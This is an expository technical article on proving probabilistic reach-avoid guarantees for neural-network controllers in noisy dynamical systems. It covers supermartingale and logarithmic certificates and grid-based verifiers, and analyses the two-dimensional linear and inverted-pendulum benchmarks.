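# Benchmark systems for verifying learned controllers under noise

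## What is verified, and how a certificate is checked

A controller is a rule that takes the state of a machine and returns an action, such as how much torque to apply to a pendulum or how hard to run each rotor of a drone. Reinforcement learning trains these rules, usually as neural networks, by trial and error and rewards them for doing well on average. Good average performance is weak assurance when one failure can wreck the machine or hurt somebody. Formal verification aims to prove that, from every permitted starting state, the controlled system does what it should with at least a stated probability. The guarantee has to be probabilistic because the systems are noisy. Wind pushes a drone about, and no model of a pendulum matches the real one exactly.

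Researchers test methods for finding such proofs on a small set of model systems, ranging from two-dimensional linear systems to quadrotors with eight state variables. Some of these benchmarks are much harder than others, and the difference is only partly due to their equations of motion.

### The system and the specification

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the system is in a state $x_t$, a vector of $d$ real numbers such as an angle and an angular velocity, and it moves on according to

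$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, \omega_t).$$

Here $f$ is the dynamics, $u_t$ the action and $\omega_t$ a random disturbance drawn independently at each step from a fixed distribution $\mu$. The policy $\pi$ determines the action from the current state alone, $u_t = \pi(x_t)$. Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives the closed-loop system, in which only the noise remains undetermined. For each starting state, every future event then has a definite probability.

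*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual assumptions. The state space $X$ and the set of possible noise values are closed and bounded, and $f$ and $\pi$ are Lipschitz continuous. A function $g$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L_g$ if moving its input by a distance $s$ never moves its output by more than $L_g \cdot s$. Distance here is the sum of absolute differences over the coordinates (the 1-norm).

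The specification is the demand on the closed loop. Most of the benchmarks use a reach-avoid specification, which names a set of initial states $X_0$, a target set $X_T$, an unsafe set $X_U$ and a threshold probability $\rho$. It holds if, for every $x_0 \in X_0$,

$$\Pr\big[\text{for some } t:\ x_t \in X_T \text{ and } x_0, \dots, x_t \notin X_U\big] \ \ge\ \rho .$$

The formula applies "for every" initial state, so it must hold even from the worst one. It sets no deadline for reaching the target and no condition on what happens afterwards, so a system that reaches the target, drifts out and crashes still satisfies it.

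A safety specification drops the target and requires only that the system stay out of $X_U$, either forever or for $H$ steps. The noise can determine which of these is worth verifying. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, give the example of a bounded safe set with Gaussian noise added to the state at every step. Because the noise is unbounded, a disturbance eventually pushes the system out of the safe set. The probability of staying safe forever is therefore zero, and a useful guarantee must cover a finite horizon.

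For stability, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, require the state to converge with probability 1, from everywhere in $X$, to a region that the closed loop cannot leave once inside. Because the system cannot leave, it is enough to prove that it reaches the region with probability 1. They use a region instead of a single point because noise can keep the system from coming to rest. In their illustration, a policy brings the noise-free system to rest at one point but leaves the noisy system scattered around it.

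A benchmark consists of dynamics, noise, a state space, initial, target and unsafe sets, and a threshold or a horizon. The equations alone do not identify it. Badings and colleagues tested one linear system, with the same matrices, under two layouts of its sets. Their baseline verifier succeeded on the easier layout up to $\rho = 0.999$ but failed on the harder one even at $\rho = 0.8$.

### Two kinds of certificate

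A certificate proves that a controller meets its specification by replacing a question about infinitely many long trajectories with conditions on single steps. Simulation cannot provide this proof because it covers only finitely many starting states and gives only statistical estimates. The standard certificate is the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) for reach-avoid specifications and the stochastic barrier function for safety over a finite horizon. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the RASM. In the table, $x'$ is the random state one step after $x$.

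| | RASM $V$ | Stochastic barrier function $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| All states | $V(x) \ge 0$ | $B(x) \ge 0$ |
| Initial states | $V(x) \le 1$ | $B(x) \le \eta$ |
| Unsafe states | $V(x) \ge \frac{1}{1-\rho}$ | $B(x) \ge 1$ |
| One step | $\mathbb{E}[V(x')] \le V(x) - \varepsilon$, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ | $\mathbb{E}[B(x')] \le B(x) + c$, for some fixed $c \ge 0$ |
| Where the step condition applies | outside the target, where $V(x) < \frac{1}{1-\rho}$ | outside the unsafe set |
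| Conclusion | reach-avoid with probability at least $\rho$ | unsafe within $H$ steps with probability at most $\eta + cH$ |

A RASM must be non-negative and satisfy three further conditions: the initial, safety and expected-decrease conditions. Under these conditions, $V$ behaves like a gambler's holdings in an unfavourable game. A gambler who starts with one coin and loses on average at every round has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding ten coins. Similarly, with $\rho = 0.9$ the unsafe states have $V \ge 10$, so the system has at most a one in ten chance of reaching them.

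The proof, following Badings and colleagues, makes this exact. Fix an initial state $x_0$ and let $\sigma$ be the first step at which the system is in the target or $V$ has reached $\frac{1}{1-\rho}$. Freeze the process from then on. Before $\sigma$ the value of $V$ drops by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average. It starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so

$$\varepsilon \cdot \mathbb{E}[\sigma] \ \le\ V(x_0) \ \le\ 1 ,$$

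and $\sigma$ is finite with probability 1. The frozen values form a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds the present one, and therefore $\mathbb{E}[V(x_\sigma)] \le V(x_0) \le 1$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ reaches a level $a$ with probability at most $m/a$. Applied to $V(x_\sigma)$ this gives

$$\Pr\Big[V(x_\sigma) \ge \tfrac{1}{1-\rho}\Big] \ \le\ (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[V(x_\sigma)] \ \le\ 1-\rho .$$

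In every other case, which has probability at least $\rho$ in total, the process stopped because it reached the target. $V$ stayed below $\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ up to and including that step. Since $V$ is at least $\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ in every unsafe state, the system visited none of them.

The strict decrease by $\varepsilon$ ensures that the process eventually stops. Without it, $V$ could stay constant forever. The decrease also guarantees that the process stops after at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average, which the specification does not require.

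Cao and colleagues classify the RASM conditions as sound but not complete, so a failed search for a RASM is no evidence that the policy is unsafe. The true probability of success may also be well above the certified bound. Žikelić and colleagues exclude $\rho = 1$ unless the unsafe set is empty, because the level $\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ is undefined there.

The definition of the system also contains a condition that is easy to miss, that $f$ maps $X$ back into $X$. If noise can push the state outside the box where $V$ is defined, the expectation in the step condition is undefined and the theorem fails. Cao and colleagues point out that many systems are not guaranteed to stay in any bounded set. The fix is to treat everything outside the box as unsafe by requiring $V \ge \frac{1}{1-\rho}$ there.

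The barrier function rests on the same reasoning with a weaker step condition. $B$ may grow, by at most $c$ per step on average. After $H$ steps, or on first entering the unsafe set if that comes sooner, its expected value is at most $\eta + cH$, and Markov's inequality at level 1 turns this into the bound in the table. The allowance $c$ makes the condition much easier to meet, at a price that rises with the horizon. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $c = 0.001$, the failure bound is 0.02 for 10 steps, 0.11 for 100, and worthless for 1,000. (Certificates that vary with time can spend the allowance less evenly.)

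When $c = 0$, the bound no longer depends on the horizon, and the two kinds of certificate overlap. Žikelić and colleagues note that a RASM with an empty target and $\varepsilon = 0$ is a stochastic barrier function for unlimited time. Dividing $V$ by $\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ puts it in the form used in the table, with $\eta = 1-\rho$.

### The learner-verifier loop

The learner-verifier loop trains a RASM for a neural policy as a second neural network, rather than relying on one written by hand, and then checks it. In the version by Badings and colleagues, the policy and the RASM each have three hidden layers of 128 neurons.

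1. Reinforcement learning produces an initial policy, with no guarantee attached.
2. The learner trains $V$ on sampled states. Its loss is positive wherever $V$ is too high on an initial state, too low on an unsafe one, or fails to decrease on average over a handful of sampled disturbances.
3. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space. If they all hold, the loop ends with a proof.
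4. Otherwise the verifier returns the states where the check failed, the learner adds them to its training data, and training resumes.

Training does not need to be precise, because a certificate is accepted only if it passes the verifier's check. Imprecise training slows the process but does not make it unsound. Even a training loss of zero does not prove that a certificate is valid, because the learner estimates expectations from samples.

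In step 4 the learner usually adjusts the policy along with the certificate, and the final guarantee then applies to the adjusted policy. Žikelić and colleagues started from deliberately undertrained policies on three benchmarks. Their loop verified none of them with the policy frozen, but verified two when it could also adjust the policy. A method may therefore do well on a benchmark by repairing controllers, yet be much weaker at verifying a fixed controller.

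### Checking infinitely many states on a grid

The verifier cannot check every state in $X$ individually because there are infinitely many. Instead, it covers $X$ with box-shaped cells and must use a computation at each cell's centre to draw a conclusion about all the states inside. Badings and colleagues define the cell around a centre $\tilde{x}$ as all points whose coordinates each differ from those of $\tilde{x}$ by at most $\tau/d$, where $\tau$ is the mesh size. Every point in the cell is then within 1-norm distance $\tau$ of the centre.

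The initial and safety conditions involve only the values of $V$, so the verifier can check them with interval bound propagation. This method takes the range of each input over a cell, computes the range that each neuron of the first layer can have, and repeats this layer by layer up to the output. This gives a lower bound $V_{LB}$ and an upper bound $V_{UB}$ on $V$ over the cell, though the bounds are often not tight. The verifier requires $V_{UB} \le 1$ on cells that touch $X_0$ and $V_{LB} \ge \frac{1}{1-\rho}$ on cells that touch $X_U$.

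The expected-decrease condition takes more work, because it compares $V$ at a state with $V$ at that state's random successor. Suppose the true state is $x$ and the centre of its cell is $\tilde{x}$, at most $\tau$ away. The policy's actions at the two points differ by at most $L_\pi \tau$, so state and action together differ by at most $(L_\pi + 1)\tau$. For the same disturbance the successors differ by at most $L_f (L_\pi + 1)\tau$, and the values of $V$ there by at most

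$$\tau K, \qquad K = L_V \cdot L_f \cdot (L_\pi + 1).$$

If the average value of $V$ after one step from the centre lies below $V_{LB}$ by more than this margin, the decrease holds for every state in the cell. The verifier therefore checks

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(f(\tilde{x}, \pi(\tilde{x}), \omega))\big] \ <\ V_{LB}(\tilde{x}) - \tau K$$

for each cell that reaches outside the target and has $V_{LB} < \frac{1}{1-\rho}$. (The expectation itself needs an upper bound, which comes from cutting up the noise values in a similar way.) To get a feeling for the sizes, take $L_V = 10$, $L_f = 1$ and $L_\pi = 4$. Then $K = 50$, and with $\tau = 0.01$ the certificate must drop by more than 0.5 at the centre of each such cell. A certificate that decreases by 0.1 everywhere is a perfectly good RASM and still fails this check. It passes once $\tau$ is below 0.002, or somewhat less, since $V_{LB}$ lies below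 the value at the centre.

A failed cell can mean that $V$ is wrong or merely that the cell is too big. Badings and colleagues distinguish these cases by checking the cell's centre. If the centre violates the original condition, no refinement can help, and the learner has to try again. If the centre satisfies the condition but not by the required margin, the verifier splits only that cell. Local splitting saves a lot of computation, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension, as Lechner and colleagues had noted of their own grid.

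Verifiers also differ in the margin they use. The earlier papers by Lechner and colleagues and by Žikelić and colleagues used $K = L_V \cdot (L_f \cdot (L_\pi + 1) + 1)$. The extra $L_V$ covers the variation of $V$ inside the cell, which Badings and colleagues bound with interval bound propagation instead, usually more tightly. So the same certificate on the same grid can pass the newer check and fail the older one.

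All these margins depend on the verifier's bounds on $L_V$ and $L_\pi$. Computing the smallest Lipschitz constant of a neural network exactly is intractable, so verifiers use an upper bound, traditionally the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. This treats the worst-case output of each layer as the worst-case input to the next. Badings and colleagues weight each neuron by how much it can influence the output, and also use the fact that the ReLU, a common activation function, is the average of the identity and absolute value functions. In a small example with one hidden layer, the traditional bound is 10, weighting the neurons reduces it to 6, and combining both ideas reduces it to 4. For a fixed certificate, a smaller bound on $L_V$ allows a proportionally coarser mesh.

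### Why high thresholds are expensive

Better bounds cannot get below the true Lipschitz constant, and for a RASM that constant has a floor. $V$ is at most 1 on initial states and at least $\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ on unsafe ones. It has to climb from one level to the other within the distance between the two sets, so

$$L_V \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\mathrm{dist}(X_0, X_U)} \left( \frac{1}{1-\rho} - 1 \right).$$

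At distance 1, the floor is 9 for $\rho = 0.9$, 99 for $\rho = 0.99$ and 999,999 for $\rho = 0.999999$, and halving the distance doubles the floor.

The mesh has to follow. At an initial state outside the target $V$ is at most 1, and its expected next value is at least 0, so the margin $\tau K$ must be smaller than 1. Inserting the floor for $L_V$ gives

$$\tau \ <\ \frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{dist}(X_0, X_U)}{L_f (L_\pi + 1)} .$$

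Each additional nine in the threshold thus shrinks the permitted cells there by roughly a factor of ten in every dimension. This limit applies however good the controller is, even to a policy that never fails in practice.

Badings and colleagues get round it by training the logarithm of a RASM. A logRASM $W$ satisfies $W \le 0$ on initial states, $W \ge \log\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ on unsafe states, and

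$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp W(x')\big] \ \le\ W(x) - \varepsilon$$

outside the target, wherever $W(x) < \log\frac{1}{1-\rho}$. Its exponential is a RASM, so the guarantee is unchanged. The climb is now much shorter:

$$L_W \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\mathrm{dist}(X_0, X_U)} \log \frac{1}{1-\rho} .$$

At distance 1 this comes to about 2.3 for $\rho = 0.9$ and 13.8 for $\rho = 0.999999$.

The verifier can use the Lipschitz constant of $W$ directly, which preserves the saving. Converting back would require the constant of $\exp W$, which can be larger by a factor of $\frac{1}{1-\rho}$. Moving from the centre of a cell to another point in it raises $W$ at the successor by at most $\tau K$ (with $L_W in place of $L_V$ in $K$), so it multiplies $\exp W$ by at most $e^{\tau K}$. That factor comes out of the expectation, and taking the logarithm turns it back into $\tau K$. The check is therefore $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp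 W] < W_{LB} - \tau K$. For a cell with $W_{LB} = 5$, $\rho = 0.9999$, $K = 20$ and $\tau = 0.001$, the expected value of $\exp W$ must be below 145.5. Under the converted check it would have to be below −51.6, which is impossible because $\exp W$ is always positive. Raising that threshold to 145.5 would require cells more than 60 times finer in each dimension.

The condition is stricter than requiring $W$ to decrease on average, because $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp W]$ is never smaller than $\mathbb{E}[W]$ by Jensen's inequality. Rare jumps to high values therefore weigh heavily. At this point in their paper, Badings and colleagues call the condition easier, which reverses the inequality. In their experiments, the smaller range of values outweighed this drawback. With $\rho = 0.999999$, a RASM must reach values of a million, whereas the four logRASMs they plot stay between −20 and 75.

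### Other ways to check a certificate

A grid with Lipschitz margins is one verifier among several.

- Satisfiability solvers search for a state that violates a condition, and their failure to find one is itself a proof, but they do not scale to large neural networks.
- Branch and bound, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, splits the input region or fixes whether a given neuron is active, bounds the network on each piece, and continues until every piece passes or one yields a counterexample; according to Badings and colleagues it scales as badly with the dimension of the state space as a grid does.
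- Sum-of-squares (SOS) programs find a polynomial certificate and its proof in a single optimization, but they need polynomial dynamics and, as Žikelić and colleagues observe, also scale poorly with dimension.

The choice of verifier is tied to the choice of certificate. SOS programs rely on convexity, meaning that any mixture of two valid certificates is also valid. Cao and colleagues show that the RASM conditions lack this property because the region where $V$ must decrease depends on $V$ itself. Barrier conditions that apply on a fixed region are convex. Work with polynomials has therefore centered on barrier functions and work with neural networks on RASMs, and the two groups often use different benchmarks and specifications.

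When both approaches are tried on the same system, the neural one does not always do better. On a two-dimensional predator-prey model, Cao and colleagues found polynomial certificates of degree 12 for a threshold of 0.9 in about six seconds, while their neural loop found none. They gave the loop only ten iterations and networks with hidden layers of four or eight neurons, so the result is weak evidence against neural certificates. It does suggest that success on a small polynomial system is not much of an achievement for a neural method.

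### From ranking supermartingales to logRASMs

Ranking supermartingales come from program analysis, where Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced them in 2013 to prove that programs with random choices terminate. Lechner and colleagues applied them to control. If a non-negative function $V$ decreases by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average from every state outside a region, the system reaches that region with probability 1, in at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ steps on average from the initial state $x_0$. They also built the first grid check of this kind for neural certificates and tested it on a linear system and a pendulum.

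Such a certificate cannot express a probability below 1, and it has no unsafe set. Žikelić and colleagues added both features by comparing the level of $V$ on initial states with its level on unsafe ones. Later work replaced the fixed decrease $\varepsilon$ with a decrease by a fixed proportion, $\mathbb{E}[V(x')] \le \gamma V(x)$ with $\gamma < 1$. Taking logarithms gives the step condition of a logRASM, with $\varepsilon = -\log \gamma$.

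Several papers from 2026 extend this work, mostly to settings other than that of the classic benchmarks. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* applies ranking supermartingales to Markov decision processes, the general model of sequential decisions with random outcomes, when the transition probabilities are unknown. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* defines a certificate as any bounded function that never exceeds a fixed policy's true reach-avoid probability, and derives such functions from equations suited to learning in black-box environments.

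*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the certificate needs separate training. Reinforcement learning often estimates a value function, which gives a policy's expected discounted reward from each state. The paper proves that, under a suitable reward and for a policy that satisfies its specification with probability 1, a constant minus the value function is a valid supermartingale certificate. The theorem covers continuous state spaces, but the experiments use finite grid worlds, where a computer can solve for the value function and check every state. On a continuous system, the value function would be an approximation, and someone would still have to verify it between the grid points.

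## The two-dimensional linear system

The smallest benchmark has two state variables, one action and linear dynamics. Badings and colleagues write it as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + W \omega_t,$$

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.045 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.005 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The state space is $X = [-1.5, 1.5]^2$ and the action lies in $[-1, 1]$. The two components of the disturbance $\omega$ are independent, and each follows the triangular distribution on $[-1, 1]$ with density $1 - |z|$.

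$x_1$ can be thought of as a position and $x_2$ as a velocity with friction. At each step, $x_2$ loses a tenth of its value and $x_1$ moves by 0.045 times $x_2$. The analogy is loose because the action shifts both variables directly. The noise is small compared with a full action, which moves $x_1$ by 0.45 and $x_2$ by 0.5, or 45 and 100 times the largest disturbance to each variable.

The formula can take the state outside the box. From the corner $(1.5, 1.5)$ with no action, $x_1$ moves to about 1.57. The requirement that the dynamics map $X$ into itself therefore holds only for policies that push the state inwards near the edges.

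### Three published versions

The system goes back at least to Lechner and colleagues, and later papers kept $A$ and $B$ but changed nearly everything else.

| | Lechner and colleagues | Žikelić and colleagues | Badings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry of $W$ | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| State space | $\lvert x_1\rvert + \lvert x_2\rvert \le 0.5$ | $[-1.5, 1.5]^2$ | $[-1.5, 1.5]^2$ |
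| Specification | stability, with probability 1 | reach-avoid, standard layout | reach-avoid, standard and hard layouts |
| Hidden layers in the certificate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Best result | verified in 559 s | $\rho = 0.967$ | $\rho = 0.999999$ |

In the 2021 version, the state had to converge to the region $|x_1| + |x_2| \le 0.2$, and the verifier needed a mesh of 0.002. Lechner and colleagues also tried starting from a mesh of 0.01 and refining only the cells that failed, but that run took 3,007 seconds. The same refinement saved time on their other benchmark.

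Žikelić and colleagues introduced the standard reach-avoid layout. They allowed three hours per run and reported the highest threshold that their loop could verify. For comparison, they trained a ranking supermartingale while ignoring the unsafe set, rescaled it, and calculated the bound implied by its values on the unsafe states. This bound was 83.4%, compared with 93.3% for a RASM. Their repair experiment reached 96.7%, even though it started from a policy with a fifth of the training. Differences of a few percentage points on this benchmark may therefore mean little.

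### The two layouts

Badings and colleagues kept the standard layout and added a harder one.

| | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states $X_0$ | $0.2 \le \lvert x_1\rvert \le 0.25$, $\lvert x_2\rvert \le 0.1$ | $1.3 \le \lvert x_1\rvert \le 1.4$, $\lvert x_2\rvert \le 0.1$ |
| Target $X_T$ | $[-0.2, 0.2]^2$ | $[-0.2, 0.2]^2$ |
| Unsafe states $X_U$ | $[1.4, 1.5] \times [0, 1.5]$ and its mirror image $[-1.5, -1.4] \times [-1.5, 0]$ | $0.7 \le \lvert x_1\rvert \le 0.9$, $\lvert x_2\rvert \le 0.2$ |
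| Distance from $X_0$ to $X_U$ | 1.15 | 0.4 |

In the standard layout, the initial states touch the target and the unsafe states lie at the far edges of the box. In the hard layout, the initial states lie near an edge, with an unsafe block between them and the target. Both layouts use the same matrices, noise and target, so any difference in difficulty comes from the initial and unsafe sets.

### The control problem is easy

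In the standard layout one step is enough. Take any initial state with $x_1$ in $[0.2, 0.25]$ and apply the constant action $-0.2$. Then

$$x_1' = x_1 + 0.045\,x_2 - 0.09 + 0.01\,\omega_1 \ \in\ [0.0955,\ 0.1745],$$

$$x_2' = 0.9\,x_2 - 0.1 + 0.005\,\omega_2 \ \in\ [-0.195,\ -0.005].$$

Both ranges lie inside the target for every possible disturbance. The system is symmetric, so the action $+0.2$ does the same on the left side. A single linear rule, $u = -0.8\,x_1$, also works for both sides in one step. The true probability of success is then exactly 1.

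Even a policy that always outputs zero does well. With $u = 0$, the quantity $M = x_1 + 0.45\,x_2$ changes only through the noise, which has mean zero, so $M$ is a fair game. It starts at 0.295 at most on the right-hand side, and $|x_2|$ never exceeds 0.1. Stop the system when $x_1$ falls to 0.2, which puts it in the target, or rises to 1.4. In the first case $M$ is at least 0.14 and in the second at least 1.355. Since the expected value of $M$ has not changed, the second case has a probability of at most

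$$\frac{0.295 - 0.14}{1.355 - 0.14} \approx 0.13 .$$

Doing nothing therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.87, which is above the lowest threshold in the experiments, $\rho = 0.8$. This is a good reason to try trivial policies before running a verifier.

The hard layout does require some control. A policy that creeps towards the target fails. A constant action of $-0.03$, for example, lets $x_2$ settle near $-0.15$ and moves $x_1$ by about 0.02 per step, so the state is bound to land in the block. A policy that pushes hard passes underneath it. The rule $u = -0.8\,x_1$, cut off at $\pm 1$, does this:

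1. From any initial state on the right the action is $-1$. The next state has $x_1$ between 0.83 and 0.97 and $x_2$ between $-0.6$ and $-0.4$. It is level with the block in $x_1$ but well below it in $x_2$.
2. One step later $x_1$ lies between 0.49 and 0.61, past the block.
3. From there the closed-loop system is linear, and its matrix has eigenvalues of modulus 0.77, so the state spirals in towards the origin. $x_1$ stays far from both blocks, and the noise cannot hold either variable more than about 0.11 from zero, so the state enters the target.

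Without noise, the trip from $(1.35, 0)$ takes 16 steps. The rule again succeeds for every sequence of disturbances. This one-line rule therefore solves both layouts with probability 1, so any difficulty in verification must come from the proof.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) gives indirect support. It reuses certificates and policies trained by Badings and colleagues, including six pairs for the linear system's "layout 0" and two for its "layout 1". To get longer trajectories, its experiments divide the drift per step by 20 and the noise by $\sqrt{20}$, and reduce the controller to a half or a quarter of its strength. They also add fluctuating sensor offsets of 0.30 to 0.40, which are larger than the distance from start to target in the standard layout.

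### What the proof requires

At $\rho = 0.999999$ the floors on a RASM's Lipschitz constant, which depend on the distance from $X_0$ to $X_U$, are

$$\frac{999{,}999}{1.15} \approx 870{,}000 \ \text{ (standard)}, \qquad \frac{999{,}999}{0.4} \approx 2{,}500{,}000 \ \text{ (hard)}.$$

For a logRASM, which has to climb only 13.8, they are about 12 and 35.

These constants determine the size of the grid. The dynamics have $L_f = 1$, and the rule $u = -0.8\,x_1$ has $L_\pi = 0.8$, so $K = 1.8\,L_V$. The cells are squares of side $\tau$, and on initial states the margin $\tau K$ must stay below 1. For the standard layout, covering the initial states alone takes about five million cells at $\rho = 0.9999$, which a graphics card can handle, and about 50 billion at $\rho = 0.999999$. The verifier of Badings and colleagues starts with a mesh of 0.01, which covers the entire state space with 90,000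 cells.

### Runtimes

Badings and colleagues compared four verifiers. The baseline trains a RASM and bounds Lipschitz constants by the traditional product of layer norms. The other three use tighter Lipschitz bounds, a logRASM, or both. Each entry below is the average time in seconds over ten random seeds, with a limit of 30 minutes. The column headings give $\rho$ as a percentage. A dash means at least three of the ten runs hit the limit, so some runs may have succeeded. The times exclude training the initial policy, which took less than 30 seconds.

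| Layout | Verifier | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | logRASM, tighter bounds | 47 | 50 | 52 | 52 | 50 | 51 | 42 |
| | logRASM | 54 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 51 |
| | RASM, tighter bounds | 45 | 42 | 51 | 79 | 180 | 545* | – |
| | baseline | 88 | 89 | 86 | 308 | 699 | – | – |
| Hard | logRASM, tighter bounds | 103 | 109 | 109 | 110 | 127 | 138 | 175* |
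| | logRASM | 283 | 386 | 497 | 668 | – | – | – |
| | RASM, tighter bounds | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| | baseline | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

(* One of the ten runs hit the limit.)

On the standard layout, the results closely match the arithmetic. RASMs get slower as the threshold rises and fail when the grid becomes enormous. With logRASMs, the threshold doesn't affect the running time, and tighter Lipschitz bounds help very little. This layout can therefore show that logRASMs help at high thresholds, but it is a poor test of Lipschitz bounds for methods that already use logRASMs.

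The baseline also complicates comparisons between papers. It checks nearly the same conditions as the 2022 verifier, but it certifies 0.999 in under 12 minutes, while the original reached at most 0.967 with a three-hour limit. Much of the progress on this benchmark must therefore come from the implementation, hardware and training rather than the new certificate.

Both improvements matter on the hard layout. Without tighter bounds, logRASMs take up to six times as long and fail at 0.999 and above. RASMs fail at every value tested.

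The floor on $L_V$ cannot explain that last result, because it is only 10 at $\rho = 0.8$ on the hard layout, and both RASM verifiers succeeded on the standard layout at $\rho = 0.999$, where it is about 870. The length of the trip is a more likely cause. A RASM starts at 1 or less, cannot fall below 0, and has to drop by more than $\tau K$ at the centre of every cell it is checked on. Over 16 steps, it can drop by an average of at most roughly 0.06 per step. On the standard layout, the whole drop can happen in one step. A logRASM has no lower limit, so it can keep dropping by enough at every step, however long the trip is. If this is right, logRASMs help for two separate reasons, and the second, the lack of a lower limit, applies even at modest thresholds.

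The trained networks are also steeper than the floors require. At $\rho = 0.999999$, the verifier's bound on the logRASM's Lipschitz constant averaged 84 on the standard layout and 545 on the hard one, against floors of 12 and 35. Part of the gap arises because the bound is loose. Badings and colleagues ran LipBaB, a slower algorithm that narrows down the true constant from both sides, for ten minutes on each network. On the hard layout, its lower and upper bounds averaged 92 and 421, so even the lower bound is well above the floor of 35.

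The path around the block accounts for some of this. Under the rule $u = -0.8\,x_1$, the initial state $(1.3, 0.1)$ leads in one step to states at most 0.215 from the block. The logRASM is at most 0 at the initial state and must decrease in expectation, so it must be negative at one or more of these next states. It then has to rise by 13.8 within a distance of 0.215, which raises the floor for this policy from 35 to 64. The distance between the initial and unsafe sets therefore understates the difficulty whenever the policy has to steer close to an unsafe set. A different policy could stay farther from the block, and the learner can look for one because it adjusts the policy along with the certificate.

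### Different starting policies

The initial policies in these runs were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a penalty on large Lipschitz constants. The training loss was $\|x\|_2 - 1$, the Euclidean distance from the origin minus 1. Badings and colleagues call this sensible because the unsafe states are the farthest from the origin, but that is true only in the standard layout. They list no separate loss for the hard layout, and the loss above does not account for the block there.

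They then repeated the experiment at $\rho = 0.999999$ with four other algorithms, no Lipschitz penalty, and 10,000 to 1,000,000 training steps. With the main setting of the learner's loss, every combination of algorithm and training steps passed on both layouts. Average times ranged from 55 to 180 seconds on the standard layout and from 188 to 316 seconds on the hard one. With a second setting, which gave the expected-decrease condition a hundredth of the weight and used a larger mesh in the loss, two combinations failed on the hard layout. Both involved policies trained for a million steps. The same two algorithms passed after 10,000 and 100,000 steps.

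More training did not make these policies easier to verify, and sometimes made them harder to verify. Badings and colleagues suggest that long training can tune a policy too closely to its reward. *Experiments for 'Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates'* (2025) provides the code for rerunning the experiments in ready-made software containers, one of which can use a graphics card.

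## The inverted pendulum in discrete and continuous time

The inverted pendulum is a rod that a motor has to balance upright. Its state is the angle $x_1$ from the vertical, in radians, and the angular velocity $x_2$. With the constants filled in, the equations of Badings and colleagues are

$$x_2' = \mathrm{clip}\big(0.9\,x_2 + 0.75 \sin x_1 + 8u + 0.02\,\omega_2,\ -5,\ 5\big),$$

$$x_1' = x_1 + 0.05\,x_2' + 0.01\,\omega_1 .$$

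The action $u$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, and both disturbances follow the same triangular distribution as in the linear system. The coefficients are $0.9 = 1 - b$, $0.75 = \delta \cdot 1.5\,G/(2l)$ and $8 = 6\delta/(ml^2)$, with time step $\delta = 0.05$, gravity $G = 10$, mass $m = 0.15$, length $l = 0.5$ and friction $b = 0.1$. The clip function limits the new velocity to $[-5, 5]$.

The term $0.75 \sin x_1$ represents gravity, which accelerates the rod in the direction it already leans. Without control, a small lean soon grows by about 16% per step. In the linear system, by contrast, a policy that does nothing often succeeds.

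### Three problems under one name

| | Lechner and colleagues | Žikelić and colleagues | Badings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| State space | $\lvert x_1\rvert + \lvert x_2\rvert \le 0.5$ | $[-0.7, 0.7]^2$ | $[-0.7, 0.7]^2$ |
| Largest angle disturbance | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Initial states | whole state space | $[-0.3, 0.3]^2$ | $[-0.3, 0.3]^2$ |
| Target | $\lvert x_1\rvert + \lvert x_2\rvert \le 0.2$ | $[-0.2, 0.2]^2$ | $[-0.2, 0.2]^2$ |
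| Unsafe states | none | $[0.6, 0.7] \times [0, 0.7]$ and its mirror image | same |
| Property | stability, with probability 1 | reach-avoid | reach-avoid |
| Best result | verified in 176 s | $\rho = 0.921$ | $\rho = 0.999999$ |

The largest velocity disturbance was 0.002 in the earliest version and is 0.02 in the latest, ten times as much.

Lechner and colleagues needed two rounds of the learner-verifier loop and a mesh of 0.01 when they refined only the cells that failed. Without that refinement, they needed five rounds and a mesh of 0.002, and the run took 2,020 seconds. They also used the pendulum to test how tightly their verifier bounds an expected value, comparing the bound with an average over 1,000 sampled successors at 100 random states. The bound was tight even when they divided the noise into a modest number of cells.

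Their choice of sets has a flaw, at least in the equations as published. Take the corner $(0.5, 0)$ of the diamond-shaped state space and let $v$ be the new velocity. If the angle disturbance is positive, the new state satisfies

$$|x_1'| + |x_2'| \ \ge\ 0.5 + 0.05\,v + 0.005\,\omega + |v| \ >\ 0.5 .$$

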